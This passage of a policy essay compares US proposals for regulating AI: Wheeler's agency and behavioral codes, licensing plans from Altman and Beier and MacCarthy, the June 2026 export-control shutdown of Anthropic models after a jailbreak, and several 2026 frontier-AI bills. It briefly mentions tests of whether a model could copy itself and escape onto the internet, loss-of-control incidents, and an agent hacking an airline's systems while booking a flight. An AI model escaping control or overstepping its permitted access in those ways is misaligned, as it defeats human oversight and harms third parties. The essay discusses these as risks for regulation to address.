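Government agencies also differ in their power to change the rules. The SEC can reject or change a FINRA rule. FERC can approve a NERC standard, send it back or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot write the standard itself. Wheeler's agency could edit or replace a code, so it would have more power over the rules than FERC has.

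AI companies may not cooperate as willingly as phone makers or utilities do. A phone maker gains when its phones connect to every network, and a power company wants to stop a neighbor's failure from spreading to its own grid. A company that sells voice-cloning software loses little when a customer uses it to defraud a stranger, and a consent check might cost it sales. Brokerage is a closer comparison, because a broker can profit by cheating a client. FINRA handles that problem with inspectors and penalties rather than relying on brokers' goodwill.

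Industry could also capture the process, so that the rules serve the companies instead of the public. Wheeler acknowledges that it is "entirely natural" for industry-made rules to benefit their makers. His safeguards are the agency's opening report, the seats for outsiders and the agency's power to edit. In the 2021 version, the agency also picks the group's members. But the companies will know more about their products than anyone else involved, and the largest can send staff to every meeting. They might propose a consent test that only they can afford to run, and an agency without its own engineers might not notice.

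### Altman asks for a license

The best-known licensing proposal came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023.

When another senator asked for specific reforms, Altman named three, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. A model would have to pass safety tests before release, including one of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results.

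Altman wanted this system for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, and did not think the models of 2023 needed it. Of the other witnesses, the AI researcher Gary Marcus favored a safety review like the one for new drugs, while Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

Nine days later, Altman said that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law. Fortune (2025) described his May 2025 Senate testimony as "worlds away" from his earlier appeal. His position had shifted again by December 2026, when he and OpenAI's Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of the future (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

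### Wheeler's case against licensing

Wheeler was wary of licensing in 2023 but left some room for it. He rejected it more firmly in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), where he called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" because he agreed with its proposals for an agency and standards but not with its proposal for licenses.

His main evidence is his own experience with the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcast licenses were supposed to prevent interference and also promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Over the years, he writes, the industry got those obligations weakened or removed, and the licenses came to protect the businesses that held them. He expects an AI license to work the same way. A newcomer would have to win over a regulator before it could compete for customers, and the big companies would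 have more influence with that regulator.

This comparison is only partly sound. The FCC has to limit the number of licenses because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place. An AI regulator would have no such reason, and could license every company whose model passed. The cost of passing would still favor large companies, but how much would depend on where Congress set the threshold. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit, while a small startup may not.

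Wheeler also argued that AI licenses would be hard to enforce. The FCC sends out vehicles with direction-finding equipment to hunt for unlicensed "pirate" radio stations. One station it closed while he was there consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He predicted "pirate AI" as well, because anyone can download an open model, modify it and run it without asking permission.

That prediction looks even more plausible in late 2026. The best open models now come from China and are some months behind the leading American models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) describes Chinese models as near the frontier, cheaper and increasingly easy to deploy. In November the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model, on his laptop. An American license requirement would do little to constrain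 a Chinese developer that publishes its models for anyone to download.

Licensing could still delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. If a new model is unusually good at finding security flaws, a few months' delay before everyone has something similar would let software companies fix many of those flaws. Open models are just as much of a problem for Wheeler's codes, because a scammer who runs a voice-cloning model at home can ignore a consent rule as easily as a license requirement.

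Instead of licenses, Wheeler wants standards for a product's effects that would apply to every AI provider. His favorite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that emitted a weak radio signal. The FCC required that the toy not interfere with other people's radio equipment, but left its design to the manufacturer. Building codes similarly require a house to withstand an earthquake without specifying how the carpenter should drive a nail. For the most powerful models, he would also accept some direct requirements, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior.

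The Elmo example is awkward for an opponent of licensing, because FCC rules require manufacturers to establish that such a device complies before they sell it. A standard for effects can therefore include a check before sale, and some AI risks would require one. An agency can tighten the code after counting complaints about cloned voices, but it can't wait for a model to help someone make a pathogen before deciding that the model was unsafe.

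### Beier and MacCarthy's licenses

In July 2026, Beier and MacCarthy proposed a system for risks of that kind. David Beier is a managing director at the investment firm Bay City Capital. They would limit the standards, at least at first, to three dangers:

- cyberattacks, including large data breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure
- biological weapons and new viruses
- loss of control, meaning harmful actions that an AI system takes without meaningful human oversight

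To get a license for a frontier model, a company would need an audit by an approved, independent organization. The auditors would apply standards from a neutral technical agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would consult industry, academics and civil society. Serious violations would bring civil and criminal penalties. The law would apply to whoever provides the model to the public, because companies such as OpenAI and Google both develop and deploy models and could otherwise shift blame between the two roles.

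Beier and MacCarthy criticize the computing-power thresholds in earlier American and European rules as arbitrary, but they do not say what should replace them. A company with a fairly capable new model could not tell from their article whether it needed a license.

The most unusual feature of Beier and MacCarthy's licensing proposal is that a company's audit would count as approved a set time after it was submitted unless the government acted. They compare this to merger review under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, in which companies notify the government of a large merger and then wait, usually for thirty days, before completing it. The comparison leaves out that the government can still sue to undo a merger after the waiting period ends. Beier and MacCarthy do not explain whether the government could withdraw a license that it had granted by missing a deadline.

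The deadline would favor the companies whenever the regulator was short of staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office within NIST that tests AI models, has roughly thirty people, according to Rasser. If several companies submitted audits in the same month, an office of that size might let a dangerous model through because nobody had finished reading its audit. Without a deadline, however, an administration could block a company's model indefinitely by not answering, and Beier and MacCarthy had a recent reason to worry about that.

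### The order of June 2 and the shutdown of June 12

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models." Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

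Ten days later the administration imposed a license requirement anyway, under export-control law. In a letter, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming the letter. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

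The trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reportedly found it, and the company's chief executive told the treasury secretary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that it did want the government to have the power to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law.

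The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively, according to DW. The legal basis for the controls remains doubtful, because software running on an American server doesn't leave the country when a foreigner uses it. The administration had also rescinded, in May 2025, the rule that would have put model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the export-control list, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

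OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at first, reportedly at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary program was really an involuntary licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress described it in nearly the same way in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration reportedly finished its detailed framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

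### Is a formal license worse than an informal one?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had set out the standard objections soon after Altman's 2023 testimony, in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. Like Engler, it doubted that a single agency could know every field where people use AI. A regulator devoted to one industry is also especially easy to capture, because the regulator and the industry would both rather avoid disruption. Audits involve judgments about how to trade safety against privacy or accuracy, and developers update their products so often that an audit may be out of date before the auditor finishes.

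Beier and MacCarthy's proposal avoids some of these objections because its scope is narrow. Their auditors would not need to understand hiring or medicine, and it is easier to test whether a model helps people break into computer systems than whether it is fair. The objection about updates remains, because the proposal does not specify how much a company could change a model before needing a new audit.

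The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposes approval before release. But after the June shutdown, Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that the informal system lacked the protections of a formal one. A licensing law would at least require published reasons and offer a chance to appeal. He wants Congress to create a system that covers only significant risks and includes checks on the regulators. This is a notable concession from an opponent of licensing, but it does not endorse Beier and MacCarthy's plan.

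*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), published by the center-left think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting. Sexton argues that the country already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that AI companies can withdraw from a voluntary system at any time. He offers two options. CAISI could decide on each release, which would be simple and give reviewers easier access to classified information, but would leave the decision open to White House interference. Private auditors licensed by the government would be less exposed to political pressure, but AI companies would pay them, so they might approve releases too readily. Under either option, he wants CAISI's budget raised from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

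Rasser suggests a less drastic approach, in which a minor jailbreak might call for a patch and closer monitoring, a moderate risk for narrower access, and only an acute threat for an emergency order. The government would have to give its reasons in writing, and an order would lapse if the government missed a deadline. He rejects the argument that a new agency would be too easy to capture, because in June a rival's private call to a cabinet secretary led to the shutdown. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that a formal agency could improve on what happened in June. A president who controlled the agency could still misuse it.

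### Where Wheeler and MacCarthy conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the proposals address different risks. Wheeler's codes are for fraud, invasions of privacy, misinformation and unfair competition. These harms are common, and a regulator can learn from the early cases. Beier and MacCarthy's licenses are for rare harms that may be irreversible. A government could use both, requiring a license for a frontier model and applying a code to the voice-cloning product that another company builds on it.

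Wheeler's priorities now look dated. In 2024 he wrote that ordinary AI problems would shape society long before any "hypothetical apocalypse," and he gave little attention to dangers between the two. By 2026, as Sexton notes, AI models' ability to assist in cyberattacks was no longer theoretical.

Beier and MacCarthy would keep a frontier model off the market if it failed a safety test. Wheeler would allow mandatory testing, but he opposes making release depend on a license. They also interpret the industry's support differently. Beier and MacCarthy see OpenAI and Anthropic's endorsement of an Illinois law requiring annual audits as a sign of growing consensus. When the leading companies asked for licenses, Wheeler thought they wanted protection from competitors, a concern that Beier and MacCarthy's article does not address.

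The proposals conflict most over open models. Wheeler values them as a check on the largest companies, though he admits that people can misuse them. Under Beier and MacCarthy's plan, an American company would need a license before it published a frontier model for anyone to download. If auditors later found a serious danger, the government could revoke the license, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

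## How far did these ideas get in Congress?

In 2022 and 2023, senators introduced bills to create a commission for digital platforms, but none became law. In 2026, members of both chambers proposed a regulator for frontier models inside the Commerce Department. Wheeler and MacCarthy had documented contact with the sponsor of the first platform bill. The later bills resemble some of their ideas, but the resemblance alone is poor evidence of influence, because other people had proposed similar things.

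### Bennet's platform commission

Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act on May 12, 2022, according to his office's *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022). MacCarthy's August 2023 article for Brookings mistakenly gives the year as 2021. Bennet reintroduced the bill on May 18, 2023 with Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who had sponsored a House version before moving to the Senate. Altman had asked for a licensing agency at a Senate hearing two days earlier, and the idea of a new regulator had "gained steam" from that hearing, according to Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023).

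Under the later text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA in *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), the president would have appointed five commissioners, with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms. No more than three could belong to one party. The bill authorized $100 million for the first year, rising to $500 million by the fifth. It contained no clause limiting the president's power to fire commissioners, so even before the *Slaughter* decision their independence would have depended on courts reading such a limit into the law.

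Bennet's commission would have regulated platforms in line with "the public interest, convenience, and necessity," a phrase from communications law. Wheeler and a Republican former FCC chairman have since complained that the public interest standard invites abuse, a problem the commission would also have had.

The bill would have let the commission demand information from any platform, order compensation for victims, and impose penalties of up to 15 percent of a company's annual global revenue. Individuals and state attorneys general could also have sued. When one of the largest platforms wanted to buy another company, the FTC and the Justice Department would have had to give the commission's advice "substantial weight," and they could have blocked the purchase even if it broke no antitrust law. The bill required the commission to sign cooperation agreements with those two agencies and the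 FCC, but did not specify which agency would prevail if they disagreed.

The sponsors gave AI more attention in the second version. They extended the definition of an "algorithmic process" to cover software that generates content or makes decisions, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023). The bill also counted an online service as a platform if it offered users content generated mainly by algorithms, so a chatbot would have qualified.

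However, the rules on auditing algorithms and publishing risk assessments were meant only for "systemically important" platforms. To qualify, a platform's users had to interact significantly with one another, for example through groups and shared posts. Chatbot users mostly talk to the software, so a chatbot's owner might have been exempt from those rules, though the commission could have written others. A model that people download and run on their own computers probably would not have counted as an online service.

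### The Code Council

Like Wheeler's plan, the bill would have had outsiders draft behavioral codes for the agency to approve. The drafters would have been a permanent Code Council of eighteen people: six from platforms, six from public interest groups and universities, and six technical experts. The commission's chair would have appointed them, subject to the commission's approval. At least three of the six platform members would have come from the largest platforms.

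The council would have had between 180 and 360 days to vote on a draft, and the public would then have had 45 to 90 days to comment. Together, these two stages would have taken between seven and a half and fifteen months. The commission could then have adopted, changed or rejected the draft, and would have had to give its reasons publicly. It would still have had to issue the rule through ordinary rulemaking, which might have meant a second round of comments.

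Some of this improves on Wheeler's design. The twelve members from outside industry would have needed a waiver from the commission to hold a significant financial interest in online services. The council would have had to meet in public every month and publish the evidence it considered. These rules would have made capture harder, but the large platforms could still have supplied most of that evidence.

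Wheeler wants the agency to publish a report on the harm before drafting starts, but the bill did not require one. Without it, industry members would have had more room to define the problem. The bill also required the commission to review each code only once every five years, which is a long interval for a process that Wheeler calls agile, though the commission could have acted sooner.

Another limit was the bill's exemption for small platform businesses, which the Small Business Administration was to define. If the commission had ordered a code requiring a speaker's consent for voice cloning, the code would have bound a large company that offered cloning online, but a startup selling the same product might have been free to ignore it.

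### What contact did Brookings authors have with the sponsors?

Wheeler, MacCarthy and Verveer endorsed Bennet's bill in the press release he issued when he introduced it in 2022. Verveer had written the 2020 Harvard paper with Wheeler. Wheeler praised the bill's "new agile regulatory model," and MacCarthy welcomed it as a step toward a single independent agency.

The wording is also close to Wheeler's. The 2023 text urged the commission to base its policies on the duty of care and the duty to deal, and to adopt a "risk management regulatory approach." The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act one pager* (2022) already mentioned a Code Council and "behavioral codes." Wheeler had published these ideas before Bennet introduced his bill. But the two duties are centuries old, and Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge had called for a Digital Platform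 Act in 2019, before the Harvard paper appeared. Feld endorsed Bennet's bill too. Wheeler probably influenced the bill, but the endorsements do not show who suggested which clause.

Wheeler joined Bennet and Welch on a Brookings panel on October 31, 2023, the day after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. TechTarget's *Senators defend new federal agency for tackling big tech* described their shared view that Congress should not treat AI separately from its earlier failure to regulate social media. Wheeler asked whether the country could deal with AI while it still neglected privacy and competition. Bennet said, "This can't just be about AI." The bill was public by then, so the panel is better evidence of an alliance than of influence on the bill's text.

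Brookings also held an event with Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in September 2023, and another with a counsel to Senator Elizabeth Warren that November. These events do not show whether either side persuaded the other.

The Senate referred the 2023 bill to its Commerce Committee, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. TechTarget noted at the time that the bill lacked bipartisan support.

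### Warren and Graham's licenses

Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, did find a Republican partner in Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, and they introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act on July 27, 2023. It would have created a different platform commission by amending the Clayton Act, one of the main antitrust laws. The U.S. Senate's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) has separate titles on transparency, competition, privacy, national security and licenses.

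Anna Lenhart, a former technology adviser in the House, explained the licenses in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* (2023). Only a "dominant" platform would have needed one, and dominance depended on monthly users and annual sales. The platform's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer would have had to certify each year that it complied with the law. A new licensing office could have revoked the license for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused harm and that the company had failed to address.

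Warren and Graham's license would have depended on the size of the business. The license that Altman requested and the one that Beier and MacCarthy now propose would depend on what a model can do, and a company would need permission before releasing it. A shopping site with enough customers would have needed Warren and Graham's license, but a small laboratory would not have needed it to release a model that could help design a virus.

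One of Wheeler's objections to licensing is his fear that it protects established companies from newcomers. The size threshold addresses this objection because only established companies would have needed a license, and a newcomer could have grown for years before needing one.

Lenhart thought the bill's definition of a platform probably covered generative AI, since it included services that let users make queries and that display large amounts of information. If so, a dominant chatbot company might have had to tell users when it blocked a prompt and let them appeal. The competition rules could have forced Google, Amazon and Microsoft to spin off their cloud businesses, on the theory that a company should not compete with businesses that depend on its services. The privacy title, which included a duty of care, applied to companies of any size. Lenhart found it unclear whether nonprofit developers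 would be covered. She also criticized the bill for not requiring platforms to disclose their training data.

There is less evidence of Brookings influence on this bill than on Bennet's. MacCarthy wrote about it approvingly and described his own book as complementing it, but he did so two weeks after its introduction, when the text was already written. The bill's duty of care resembles Wheeler's, but judges and privacy lawyers had used the concept long before Wheeler or the bill did.

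The bill had support from both parties but made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and the legislative tracker Congress Docket lists no later action in *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023).

### The turn to frontier models

By the summer of 2026, Congress was focusing on the most capable models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have required outside audits of frontier developers. By late July they had a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as Cristina Restrepo described in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

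House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer. One would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. None of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Events outside Congress had shifted the debate. On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders about "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and about whistleblowers' accounts. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), the coalition asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no federal override of stronger state laws. Public Knowledge, which had backed Bennet's commission in 2022, signed it. The signers did not ask for a new agency, and they cared more about who sets the standards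 than about which part of the government enforces them.

The companies were lobbying too. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Shakeel Hashim judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

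### Developers, deployers and state law

Two days after Restrepo's article, Beier and MacCarthy published their criticism of the House proposal. They discussed only the Great American AI Act draft and praised its audit requirement. That requirement cannot have come from their piece, because it was already in the draft.

Their first complaint was that the draft gave different duties to developers, who build a model, and deployers, who offer it to users. The draft made this distinction partly to reduce conflicts with state law. They noted that even experts can struggle to separate a model from the surrounding software that controls access to it. If a chatbot helped someone attack a power grid, its owner might blame whichever of the two regulators weren't examining. They therefore argued that the law should cover whoever provides the model to the public.

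That works for a company that does both jobs, but it creates two new problems. First, if a small company builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's model, both companies arguably provide the model to the public, and the proposal does not settle whether the small one would need its own license. Second, a company might use a powerful model only internally. Nobody would be providing that model to the public, yet the coalition complained specifically in its letter about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

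Beier and MacCarthy's second complaint was about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. They argued that attempts at sweeping preemption had repeatedly stalled AI legislation. They said Congress should instead take exclusive charge of regulating the risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks, and leave state consumer protection, privacy and injury law alone for now.

This is a sensible compromise, but the list of subjects that Congress would take over omits loss of control, one of the three dangers their license would cover. A state could apparently keep its own rules on loss of control, so one model might face a federal audit for the other two dangers and both federal and state audits for this one. Their plan might also displace part of the Illinois audit law that they praise.

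They also wanted Congress to limit the export-control power that the administration had used against Anthropic in June. Otherwise, they argued, a president could ignore the new law and issue another order under the old one. This may be their most important point, because a license would be worth little to a company if the Commerce Department could still shut down a licensed model by letter.

### Three proposals in December 2026

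By early December, Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though she said they were still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues compared the three:

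| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Refuse approval, which every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set binding standards, block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

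MONITOR is the closest to what Beier and MacCarthy want because it combines outside testing with a license. FRONTIER would give companies the most freedom, but without binding standards, a company might not learn what counts as dangerous until the government blocked its model.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This matches what the coalition had requested in September, but gives states more power than Beier and MacCarthy would give them.

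SAFE goes furthest. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally, which would close the gap in Beier and MacCarthy's definition. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If a user asked an AI agent to find a cheap flight and the agent broke into an airline's computers, the airline could presumably sue the developer.

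The draft would also let CAISI, the government's testing office, order a company to keep its models' capabilities from growing faster than a set rate, or to maintain "meaningful human oversight" of its research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This would be a lot of responsibility for a small office that would also have to supply the evaluators. Most of the rules would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed the law in March 2027, but the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

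### Is a Commerce Department regulator the same idea?

All three proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Wheeler and MacCarthy wanted a separate commission, partly to keep the regulator at some distance from the president, who can fire the commerce secretary at any time.

After *Slaughter*, this difference is smaller, because the president could probably fire the members of a new commission too. A commission would still have some advantages. Bennet's bill required three members for a quorum, a record of every vote and a public explanation for each decision on a code. A member from the other party could have objected publicly. A secretary can decide alone, and would have to explain the decision only if Congress wrote that duty into the law.

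Under MONITOR, the Commerce Department would decide whether to approve a model. Commerce has other interests, because it also promotes American industry and administers export controls, and it sent the June letter to Anthropic. A president who wanted to use the approval power to punish a company would already control the department.

On the other hand, Commerce already has CAISI and its technical staff, so a regulator there could start sooner. Congress started with Commerce when it first regulated radio. MacCarthy's fallback also starts with an existing agency, though he had the FTC in mind.

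The subject matter differs even more than the structure. The 2026 proposals concentrate on dangerous models, while Wheeler and MacCarthy designed their agency for privacy, competition and harmful content on platforms. The proposed new regulator looks more like the frontier AI body, possibly inside the Commerce Department, that Anderljung and Korinek suggested in 2024. This is also only a resemblance, and none of the sponsors appears to have credited them or any other Brookings author.

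### The voluntary accord and the next Congress

While Congress debated, the administration relied on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Hashim and colleagues reported that in early December the White House task force responsible for the accord gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

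The accord includes audits, which Beier and MacCarthy also wanted, and it will produce them much sooner than any of the bills could. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no legal penalty, and a future president could drop the accord.

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. This should help the three proposals, since nearly all their sponsors are Democrats, but bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. To become law, the bills will also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. SAFE and Warren's commission each had one Republican sponsor, which is a start toward winning Republican support.
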